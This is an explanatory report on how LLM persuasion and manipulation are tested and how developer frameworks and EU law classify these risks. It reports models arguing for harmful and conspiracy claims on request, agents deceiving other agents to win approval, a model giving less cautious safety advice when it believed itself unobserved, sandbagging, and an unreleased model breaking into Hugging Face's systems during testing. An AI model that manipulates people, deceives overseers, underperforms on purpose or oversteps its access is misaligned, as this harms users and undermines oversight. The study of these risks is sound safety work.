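*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* is the first comparison of published automated tests on a common set of models. The researchers adapted nine tests to one setup and ran them on 15 models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-4.1 mini was the target in tests that needed one, and GPT-4o was the judge.

The tests score models in different units, so the researchers compared how each test ranked them. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. They also correlated each ranking with general capability, measured by one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of instruction following.

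| Test | What the model has to do | What the score measures | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win the target over to a claim about a social or political issue | Change in the target's stated support | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one of two arguments | How often the judge prefers its text to a reference text | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Change in stated intention | 0.63 |
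| Rewrite Text | Make a human-written text more persuasive | Rating by a program trained on people's judgements | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Get a reluctant target to agree to something harmless | The judge's rating of the attempt | 0.50 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the target to say a secret word without noticing | Share of games won | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and talk the target into donating | Average sum donated, out of $100 | −0.04 |
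| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a wrong answer | How often the target then gives that answer | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer in a debate with two other agents | Shift in the other agents' answers | Not calculated |

Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The researchers left Mislead Debate out of most of the analysis because its results were too inconsistent, partly due to their message length limit, which cut some answers short. The average correlation among the other eight tests was 0.25, with an uncertainty range of 0.00 to 0.50, and the highest correlation between any two was 0.73.

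Random error explains little of this. When the researchers split each test's items in half, the two halves produced very similar rankings of the models, and correcting for the remaining noise raised the average only to 0.29.

Most of the agreement came from the weaker models, which nearly every test ranked near the bottom. Among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own computers, the average correlation was 0.35. Among the five most capable, it was 0.00. Some drop is expected, because five models of similar ability are hard to rank. But regulators worry most about these models, and if they wanted to know which was the most persuasive, they would get a different answer from almost every test.

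### Ability and willingness

Scores on the different tests correlate weakly, partly because models refuse some tasks and not others. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every conversation in MakeMePay, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. When they left refusals out, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

That comparison counts only open refusals. In False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When it argued as instructed, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. When all the models were scored only on paragraphs that argued as instructed, False Claim's average correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. The 91% may overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's skill, since it may have supported the claims that were easiest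 to defend. Still, its low overall score was clearly due more to unwillingness than to lack of skill.

The type of task also seems to matter. The five tests that the researchers classed as rational persuasion (the first five in the table) had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another. The three manipulation tests, MakeMeSay, MakeMePay and False Claim, averaged only 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the other five. This pattern is only suggestive, because the researchers tried 18 ways of grouping the tests and none was statistically significant after correcting for the number tried. The classification is also debatable. Benign Request is classed as rational persuasion, but its prompt includes 15 manipulative strategies the model can use.

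General capability accounts for part of the agreement among the honest tests. Subjective Opinion ranked the models more like the capability tests than like any other persuasion test. Its correlation with Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to −0.01 when the researchers controlled for capability. The two tests may have agreed mainly because stronger models do most things better.

The researchers conclude that a persuasion score mixes a model's ability to persuade with its willingness to do so, and that a single score is informative only about the setting tested. They recommend using several tasks that match the risk, reporting refusals separately from success, stating how closely the scores follow general capability, and checking results against human judgements where possible. Their findings apply to their adapted versions of the tests, not to the published originals. All the tests used the same target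 and judge, which should, if anything, have made them agree more.

Even tests that measure only manipulation rank models differently. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, including bargaining, selling a product and sorting someone's email. Across the ten pairs formed from five of the settings, the average correlation between model rankings was 0.055. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. Each correlation is very uncertain because it is based on only six models, but four of the ten were negative, which would be surprising if models had a strong general tendency to manipulate.

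The main trigger for manipulation also varied between settings. It was the size of the penalty for lying in bargaining, where models could overstate how much they valued something, and the quality of the product in sales. A seller with a good product has little to hide, so a test that used only good products would make most models look honest.

### From success to attempts

If willingness affects the scores so much, testers can measure it directly. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether anyone changes their mind. An attempt is any content that appears aimed at shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. ElecTwit's tagger also counts attempts but sorts them by technique, while this test measures what a model is willing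 to argue for.

They made the change for three reasons. Researchers can't ethically measure how well a model recruits volunteers for a terrorist group. Simulated targets are a poor substitute for people. And, as with the bank chatbot's failed lie, an unsuccessful attempt still matters, because on these topics even a low success rate could cause serious harm.

In the test, a system prompt instructs the model to persuade a user of a statement. Another model plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is at most 20 out of 100. They talk for three rounds, and an automated judge decides whether each of the persuader's messages is an attempt to persuade. The 600 statements fall into six equal categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial views, conspiracy theories, undermining human control (for example, by giving an AI full access to a computer system), and acts that nearly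 everyone considers harmful, such as abducting people for ransom.

To check the judge, three researchers labelled a sample of messages. The judge matched their majority label 84% of the time. Its kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.66, slightly higher than the 0.57 among the researchers. The judge was much worse at grading the strength of a persuasion attempt, so the test records only whether there was one.

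Every model attempted persuasion on the harmless topics. On the harmful ones, GPT-4o did so for 59 of 100 statements, but it refused every request for direct help with the same acts. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion in about 30% of harmful cases, while o3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku nearly always refused. After extra training designed to remove its safeguards, GPT-4o attempted persuasion in 93% to 100% of harmful cases, depending on the kind of harm.

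Kowal, Timm and colleagues report in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025) that they told Google about their results, and that a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme positions. The most recent results, from *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026), cover three models that newer ones have since replaced. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade on harmful topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, so the improvement in Gemini 2.5 did not carry over to the next generation.

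Gemini attempted persuasion on about 90% of harmful topics when reasoning effort was set to low, and on about 25% when it was set to high. The other two models stayed near zero at either level. Removing two sentences from the prompt, one describing a research study and one urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, lowered Gemini's rate to 75%.

On conspiracy theories, even the two cautious models refused only 15–20% of the time. In 2026, Begmuratov partly reproduced the test with four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and found persuasion attempts on 85% to 100% of conspiracy statements. He also found that the safety training of small models worked less well in Uzbek.

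A model that tries to manipulate people more often may not be more effective at it, and Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro show how hard it is to tell. Google reported that the model attempted manipulation more often than earlier versions but saw no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues point out that the estimated odds of changing a belief had roughly doubled, with error margins too wide to establish a difference. They think the model had probably become more effective too, but results that imprecise are also compatible with no change.

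### Persuasion that nobody asked for

The Attempt to Persuade Eval is largely a refusal test, because the model is told to persuade. It shows what a model will do for someone with bad intentions, but not how often the model would try to influence people unprompted. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that a system that built up trust before misleading someone would pose a different problem.

A small follow-up in 2026 came closer to testing unprompted influence. GPT-4o had to give its opinion on 20 decisions about AI safety research, such as whether to withhold a model's capability scores. A judge model counted the answers that argued for the less cautious option. The judge found at least one such answer in each of four conditions: GPT-4o was given no context, or was told that its answer would shape European regulation, that this was a persuasion study, or that this was a safety test.

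Deceptive behaviour was less common when the model thought nobody was testing it, the opposite of what the experimenter expected. GPT-4o would therefore have passed a deception test that looks for worse behaviour when a model is unobserved. A fact-checker who found no false statements would also have passed it. Yet some of its advice could have led a researcher to take more risk.

The experimenter called this advice "strategic", which is a stretch. The prompt told the model to choose one of two options, and an answer that favours less caution is not necessarily an attempt to gain power for AI. Each condition was also run only once, with 20 questions, so the difference between conditions could easily disappear in a larger study.

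### Influence between AI agents

Smith and colleagues separately measured persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents. In three settings, one agent's goal was to get another to approve a data-handling proposal, a piece of code or a research report that had grounds for rejection. In the other two, the agents were equals arranging a meeting or working on the same research problem.

Across the three approval settings, instructing the agent to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, instructing it to persuade by 19 and instructing it to coerce by 6. Part of each increase comes from the test design, because the comparison runs ended at the first decision while the others could continue after a rejection. The figures also depend on how often models refused, and one Claude model refused in 95% of the runs that called for coercion. The persuasion figure includes the many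 runs in which the agent made false claims despite its instructions.

Deception again worked best in the negotiations over a meeting time. With persuasion, an agent got its preferred time in 36% of runs, compared with 3% without it. But 35% of the persuasion runs ended with no meeting, which was worse for both sides. In the research setting, the study tested only persuasion, which made the other agent 21 percentage points more likely to change direction.

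No model was consistently the best persuader. Results depended on the setting and the target model, and some models that performed well in one setting had little effect in another. Smith and colleagues conclude that testers should choose settings that resemble the intended use, because capability in one setting doesn't reliably carry over to another.

### Whether persuading a model predicts persuading a person

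The inter-agent study and most of the nine automated tests measure influence on a language model. That is the right measure for agents that negotiate with or review other agents. For a chatbot that talks to bank customers, it is a proxy for influence on people, and there is good evidence that this proxy can mislead.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people and OpenAI's o3 model play the same persuasion game. The persuader wanted the target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals and knew all their effects, while the target knew only some. Revealing everything would lead the target to a proposal the persuader didn't want, so the persuader had to work out which facts to reveal.

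Moore and colleagues first had o3 and human persuaders try to persuade a simple program that reasoned perfectly from the facts it had and ignored rhetoric. o3 did very well when it could see what the program knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find out by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well either way. When the targets were people, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, most clearly when it could see the target's knowledge and values. A test that used only the program and hid this information would therefore have ranked human persuaders above o3, the opposite of the result with people. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 can persuade people through rhetoric, without planning around what a particular person knows.

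That program was not a language model, and a language model might behave more like a person. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this with 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply on its own. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, while random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Their agreement with the posters beyond chance, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters.

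Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. But people were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced new material, while replies that stayed close to the original post did better with the models. People also responded to confident wording, which made no clear difference to the models. A persuader trained on simulated targets might therefore learn habits that work less well on people. However, it is hard to judge what will persuade someone from a single post, which reveals little about its writer, and human judges might not do much better than the models.

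*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) used six models to simulate how 391 British participants responded to Reddit comments on three topics, based on each person's demographic and personality data. When the models also knew a participant's starting opinion, five of the six showed no overall bias in direction. But the simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones and by smaller amounts. The models also failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them, which a simulated target in a persuasion test needs to do.

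Even with human judges, a test may measure how persuasive a debater sounds rather than whether they win the argument. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, staged 192 debates on British politics between 13 students and nine versions of three language models. When people compared excerpts, the nine versions took the top nine places. When a program decided the winner by the formal rules of debate, the models ranked substantially lower and the students were competitive. Under those rules, a debater loses by conceding the opponent's main claim or withdrawing their own, so the second ranking may partly reward stubbornness. Neither ranking measures whether a listener changed their mind.

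### One ability or several

Taken at face value, the scores suggest that the tests measure several different abilities. Results from the manipulation tests barely agree, and o3's rank depended on whether it faced a program or a person. Even the tests of honest persuasion may agree largely because more capable models do better at most tasks.

The best argument that the tests measure a single underlying ability is that refusals hide it in the scores. Results on False Claim disagreed with those on the other tests until the researchers counted only the attempts in which a model did as instructed, and then they agreed moderately. The researchers made that correction for only one test, so the true agreement about ability could be higher than 0.34. Developers can best check this, because they can run the tests on their models before the final safety training, when the models refuse less.

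Even if persuasion turned out to be a general skill, testers would still need separate measurements, because a model's willingness to persuade varies from task to task. Willingness matters, along with ability, when people can use a model only through the company's own chatbot. If anyone can download the model, the developer has to worry about ability, because users can train away its reluctance. These tests can still be grouped under persuasion, but a bank's regulator would learn more from a trial in which the chatbot advises people about investment funds than from its score at persuading GPT-4.1 mini to donate.

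## How developers, governments and researchers use the categories to assess risk

The right test depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A fraud investigator mainly needs to know whether a model will lie to get money, while an election official also has to worry about messages that are true but one-sided. Researchers and developers discuss four main routes from AI influence to serious harm, and no single category works for assessing all of them.

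### Four routes to harm

The most familiar route to harm is misuse, in which people use AI to defraud, recruit or campaign. Deception is the best category for fraud, because a swindler needs the victim to believe something false. But a romance scammer may chat pleasantly for weeks before asking for money, and a test that checks one message at a time could pass nearly all of them, because the lie that matters is about who is writing. Persuasion is a better category for recruitment and campaigning, which may not require lying. An extremist group can start from a real injustice, and a party can send each voter whichever true fact does its opponent the most damage.

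Products can also steer their own users. This can be deliberate, as when a bank tells its chatbot to sell a risky fund, or unintended, as when a model learns to flatter because users reward it. Manipulation is usually the best category for these cases because the objection is to the method. Customers expect a bank to sell its funds, but they object if it frightens them into buying. For companion chatbots, relationship-seeking may be a better category. An assessment that looked only for lies would miss flattery, guilt trips and carefully selected facts. If it tested only the underlying model, it would also miss the company's instructions in the system prompt.

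A third danger comes from misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. People control the money, computers and permissions that such a system might need, so it may have to win their help. Deception is the most important category here, because overseers need to know whether a system reports its own actions and abilities honestly, and persuasion tests rarely measure this. But a deception test would miss a system that got someone to approve a harmful action without saying anything false, either by making a good argument or by drawing on trust it had earned through years of accurate work.

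The slowest route is damage to the way a society forms its judgements. Suppose 100 town councils each consult a different adviser, and each adviser has a 10% chance of getting an important question wrong. About ten councils will make the mistake, and they can notice it by comparing their answers with the other ninety. If all 100 consult the same AI system, with the same 10% chance of error, the expected number of mistakes is still ten. But there is a 10% chance that every council makes the same mistake, with no council that got it right to learn from.

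Trust is the best category for this kind of harm. It can happen without anyone lying to the councils or trying to change their minds, so tests for deception and persuasion would not detect it. An assessor would need to know how many people rely on the same system and how often they check it.

### Barnes's estimate and a reply

In 2021, Beth Barnes, who based a definition of persuasion on trust, estimated that the risk from persuasive AI as a separate problem was perhaps a tenth as large as the risk from misaligned AI. She worried most that persuasive AI would help ideologies spread and keep their followers. People might then shield themselves and their children from other groups' AI, until the groups could no longer reason with one another. In the worst case, an authoritarian government could become very hard to remove.

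Barnes thought that highly persuasive AI might arrive before AI that can carry out plans over several months, because conversations are short and give developers plenty of feedback to train on. It is also easier to ask people whether an answer persuaded them than to find experts who can check whether it was correct.

She cautioned that the two problems overlap and that she found it confusing to divide them. She thought about a quarter of the catastrophes resembling alignment failure would involve persuasion across a whole society, and nearly all would involve some deception. On an arbitrary scale where misaligned AI scores 10, persuasion as a separate problem would score 1. She still thought the separate problem was large enough to be worth working on if there were practical ways to reduce it. She called her related forecasts about the technology "very made-up numbers".

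If these guesses are roughly right, someone worried mainly about catastrophe should give deception priority, since it plays a part in far more of the risk. But they are guesses that one researcher, Barnes, made in 2021 and did not derive from data.

One reader agreed with most of the argument but replied that ordinary propaganda would be dangerous enough without a charismatic chatbot. In the reader's scenario, AI gives officials, journalists and technology companies better tools, which make censorship a hundred times cheaper and double the effect of propaganda by 2026. Ideologies whose supporters have these tools spread at the expense of those whose supporters don't.

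The evidence on AI's real-world political effects is too limited to show whether propaganda has become twice as effective. But the reply is right that all the categories miss censorship, which removes messages instead of sending them. A model could sort millions of posts for a censor without deceiving or persuading anyone.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and set out what the company will do if a model has them. In December 2023, OpenAI included persuasion as one of four risk categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each category had a scale from "low" to "critical". On persuasion, a model would reach "high" if it was about as effective as a country's best human persuaders, and "critical"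 if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place.

By that standard, the 2026 experiments in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers could have delayed some releases. The comparison is not exact, since the canvassers were not necessarily among the best persuaders in Britain. But the old threshold was specific enough for outsiders to argue about whether a model had reached it.

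OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risk categories in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When OpenAI announced the change, it said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

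The reason was that persuasion did not meet the new criteria for a tracked category. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. It is reasonable to doubt that persuasion meets the last condition, because changing public opinion takes time and most of the effect fades. But a vote or a payment to a swindler can be irreversible even if the belief behind it fades.

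OpenAI's framework no longer covers persuasion aimed at the public, but it still covers deception aimed at the company's own safeguards. It lists "sandbagging" (misleading testers by deliberately underperforming) and undermining safeguards as research categories, meaning areas that might cause severe harm but don't yet qualify for tracking.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a research category. He regarded its inclusion in the framework's first version as a strength that other companies' frameworks lacked. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue.

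Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the new framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. This matters for persuasion because further training can make a model much more persuasive.

### Manipulation returns under another name

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new laws (OpenAI, 2026). The four risks it covers are cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples.

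Manipulation is probably on the list because of European rules. The framework is meant to satisfy both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Of the two, only the Code lists harmful manipulation as a risk that developers must assess, although the California law's definition of catastrophic risk includes theft by false pretences when an AI system commits it without meaningful human oversight.

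OpenAI has done much less to assess manipulation than the other three risks. It estimates the severity and probability of harm from those three and gives each a table of three tiers, with examples of what a model at each tier can do. It gives no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing beforehand.

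A good argument for monitoring is that a test before release can't show how many people a campaign will reach, which can matter more than persuasiveness. Investigators may also recognise a campaign from a pattern across hundreds of accounts, even when no single conversation looks suspicious.

But monitoring begins only after the model is available to the people who might misuse it. The company can see what its customers ask for, but not what their audiences come to believe. It can't monitor a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers. It might also miss the bank's chatbot, whose conversations would look like ordinary sales talk. Monitoring therefore works better against organised campaigns than against products that steer their users.

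In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two causes, both unrelated to persuading the public: a forthcoming model might have reached the critical level for cyber capability, and an unreleased model had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during testing.

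### Google's manipulation threshold

Google moved in the opposite direction. It added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the addition as a new category for persuasiveness, but Google's wording is narrower. In the version of April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it meets three conditions:

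1. It has manipulative capabilities strong enough to change people's beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially".
2. It can do so in identified high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people.
3. The result could reasonably be additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

If a model reached the threshold, Google would have to judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it, and support that judgment with a safety case, a structured argument based on evidence. Google also recommends protecting such a model against theft at the same level as models that reach its CBRN and cyber thresholds. It does not recommend the most expensive measures because it reasons that harm from manipulation develops more slowly than harm from other misuse, and that society has ways to defend itself.

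Google calls the threshold exploratory and says the research behind it is at an early stage. Akbulut and colleagues compared a model with information cards. This comparison suits a threshold defined against a world without generative AI, but it doesn't separate manipulation from honest persuasion. The threshold also doesn't include a figure for "substantially". Testers could find that a model greatly increased participants' odds of choosing a risky fund in an imaginary investment task and still not know whether it would do severe harm in reality.

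Google DeepMind (2026) measures both efficacy and propensity, but its threshold for manipulation depends on what a model can do. A model that often tried to manipulate people and usually failed would not reach the threshold. For CBRN, Google has a second, lower threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. It has no lower threshold for manipulation, so a model could do considerable harm to individual customers without triggering any of the framework's requirements.

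The framework also classes manipulation as misuse, so it applies only when a person exploits the model's abilities. Google has a separate threshold for misaligned models, called "stealth and situational awareness", which covers the ability to get around basic oversight and to use knowledge of the setting the model is running in. Neither threshold would describe the problem well if a misaligned model persuaded an employee to help it with a good argument.

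In October 2026, Google assessed its Gemini 4 Argon model against the manipulation threshold. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on manipulation that includes threat models and independent external testing. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has separate parts for cybersecurity and CBRN threats, but none for manipulation. Comparing a new model's results with those of earlier models, as Google did for Gemini 3 Pro, can show whether the new model is worse, but not how close any of them is to causing severe harm.

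*Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a stronger model about two weeks after Google described its safety work on Argon. Google's framework requires a full assessment before Google first releases a new frontier model. A later version needs one only if its abilities have increased materially and Google believes the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. How often Google tests for manipulation therefore depends partly on what it counts as a new model.

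*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an independent review, calls the update an improvement overall but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. This is a bigger problem for manipulation than for most other risks because the manipulation threshold leaves so much to interpretation.

### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic's equivalent document is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but left persuasion out of its commitments because it thought researchers did not yet understand the capability well enough. The policy's main thresholds concerned CBRN weapons and AI systems that could do AI research by themselves.

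This caution has some support, because persuasion tests rank models so differently that a company could meet a threshold by choosing a convenient test. The objection is that a company with no commitment has less reason to improve the tests. Google instead adopted a threshold and labelled it exploratory, which at least obliges it to publish an assessment that others can criticise.

xAI, the developer of Grok, also assesses harmful manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) puts it with CBRN and cybersecurity under "dual-use" capabilities, which people can use for good or ill.

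### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's wider measure

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) comes closest to using persuasion as a general target. The laboratory tested 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers for seven kinds of risk and sorted them into green, yellow and red zones. A green result allows routine release with continued monitoring, yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red means that development or release should stop.

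This scheme treats "persuasion and manipulation" as a single category. The laboratory describes it as causing significant shifts in the opinions of people or other models through dialogue, "especially" by hidden or unfair means and against the target's interests. In the test, however, any significant shift in opinion counts as successful persuasion and manipulation, whatever means the model used.

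Most of the models fell in the yellow zone for this category. None reached the red zone for any risk, and none reached yellow for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. The laboratory also found that newer models tended to have worse safety scores for persuasion and manipulation.

This approach lets testers measure persuasion without first deciding which arguments are fair, and it also picks up arguments that are true but one-sided. But a model could land in the yellow zone because it explains things well. The "decline in safety" among newer models may therefore be partly an increase in general ability, which predicts success on several persuasion tests.

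Counting shifts in other models' opinions is also a weak way to assess harm to people, because simulated targets don't reliably predict how people respond. The yellow rating is a reasonable cue to investigate a model further, but it isn't evidence that the model manipulates anyone.

The table compares four of the frameworks.

| Framework | Category for influence on people | What would count as reaching it | Where deception of testers or overseers belongs |
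|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | None | Not applicable | Research on sandbagging and undermining safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Harmful manipulation | No tiers yet | Loss of control |
| Google (2026) | Harmful manipulation, as misuse | Substantial, systematic change in high-stakes contexts, with severe harm | Stealth and situational awareness |
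| Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) | Persuasion and manipulation | A significant shift in opinion | Strategic deception and scheming |

All four classify deception of a model's overseers separately from persuasion of the public, even though the standard taxonomy makes deception a kind of persuasion. This is sensible because the remedies differ. If a model misleads its testers, the developer can change its training or restrict what it may do. Dealing with a propaganda campaign may mean closing accounts, warning platforms and working with governments.

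### European law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, including some manipulation. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It has three main conditions:

- **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques that people are not conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
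- **Distorted decision.** The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
- **Significant harm.** The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, someone else or a group.

A separate clause bans systems that harmfully distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a particular social or economic situation. This clause resembles the exploitation category, and it would cover a chatbot that saved its most aggressive sales tactics for customers desperate to clear a debt, if significant harm was likely.

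The Act's main ban requires both process harm, meaning a forbidden technique, and outcome harm, meaning significant harm that has occurred or is likely. It therefore does not cover honest persuasion that leads to ruin, or a trick that only gets someone to buy an umbrella. This keeps ordinary advertising legal, as the Act's preamble expressly intends, but it also makes a violation hard to prove. A regulator would have to show how the system influenced people, what they would have decided without it, and that serious harm followed or was likely.

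The conditions treat intent inconsistently. A technique has to be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, but the distortion it causes can be unintended. A chatbot that has learned from users' ratings to play down bad news may well distort their decisions, but lawyers could argue about whether the technique was purposeful. The preamble makes clear that a company need not have intended the significant harm.

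The Code of Practice covers the most capable general-purpose models, not particular products. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

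The Code's description covers more than OpenAI's definition, which mentions behaviour but not beliefs and gives only mass campaigns as examples. The Code also covers a case where a minister's trusted AI adviser lies once about something important, because the minister makes high-stakes decisions. Monitoring for coordinated campaigns would probably miss that lie. The Code lists persuasion and deception as means of manipulation, so it differs from both the standard taxonomy and Simon's view that persuasion and manipulation are opposites.

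### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also draw on the *International AI Safety Report*, which international experts write under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The 2026 edition discusses AI's influence on people under more than one type of risk. It classes "influence and manipulation" as malicious use, alongside crime, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. It treats loss of control as a malfunction, and risks to human autonomy, including overreliance on AI and attachment to companion chatbots, as systemic risks.

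This arrangement corresponds fairly well to the ways harm occurs, and it has a place for trust, which the company frameworks mostly lack. For example, it puts relying too heavily on an accurate assistant under autonomy, even though no one has deceived or manipulated the user.

The 2026 edition concludes that AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing at changing beliefs in experiments, and that people's use of AI for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread. AI has since outperformed professional persuaders in experiments, so the first conclusion is out of date. The conclusion about manipulation is still close to the evidence on real-world influence. Unlike the frameworks, the report sets no thresholds and requires nothing of developers.

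### The bank's chatbot under two sets of rules

The differences are easiest to see if testers measure the investment chatbot's conversations by the Shanghai laboratory's criterion and lawyers then consider the same conversations under Article 5.

| What the chatbot does | Shanghai criterion | Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Explains both funds fairly, and many customers come to prefer the risky one | Counts as successful persuasion and manipulation | Allowed, because it uses no forbidden technique |
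| Invents a 40% return that nobody believes | Does not count, because opinions do not shift | Arguable, because the aim was to distort decisions but nobody changed theirs |
| Invents a deadline, and customers move $1,000 each | Counts | Probably allowed, because the harm to each customer is small |
| Invents a deadline, and customers move their life savings | Counts | Probably banned |
| Gives only true facts but omits the possible losses, and customers move their life savings | Counts | Depends on whether the omission is a deceptive technique |

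The Shanghai criterion classifies the fair explanation and the invented deadline the same way. Article 5 distinguishes them, but only by technique and harm, which the testers would not have measured. Harm also depends on how much the customer invests. In a bad year, the risky fund loses 25% and the stable one 2%, so choosing the risky fund costs someone investing $1,000 an extra $230, and someone investing savings of $200,000 an extra $46,000.

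The result under Google's threshold would probably be the same in every row, because the threshold concerns whether the underlying model could cause harm on a severe scale, not how one bank uses it. Google's threshold has no figure for severe harm, but OpenAI's governance framework gives the example of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. If each customer lost $230, the bank's chatbot would have to mislead about 4.3 million customers to cause $1 billion in losses, and a regulator might not count millions of separate sales as one incident. A bank could therefore break European law with a model that had passed its developer's test for harmful manipulation.
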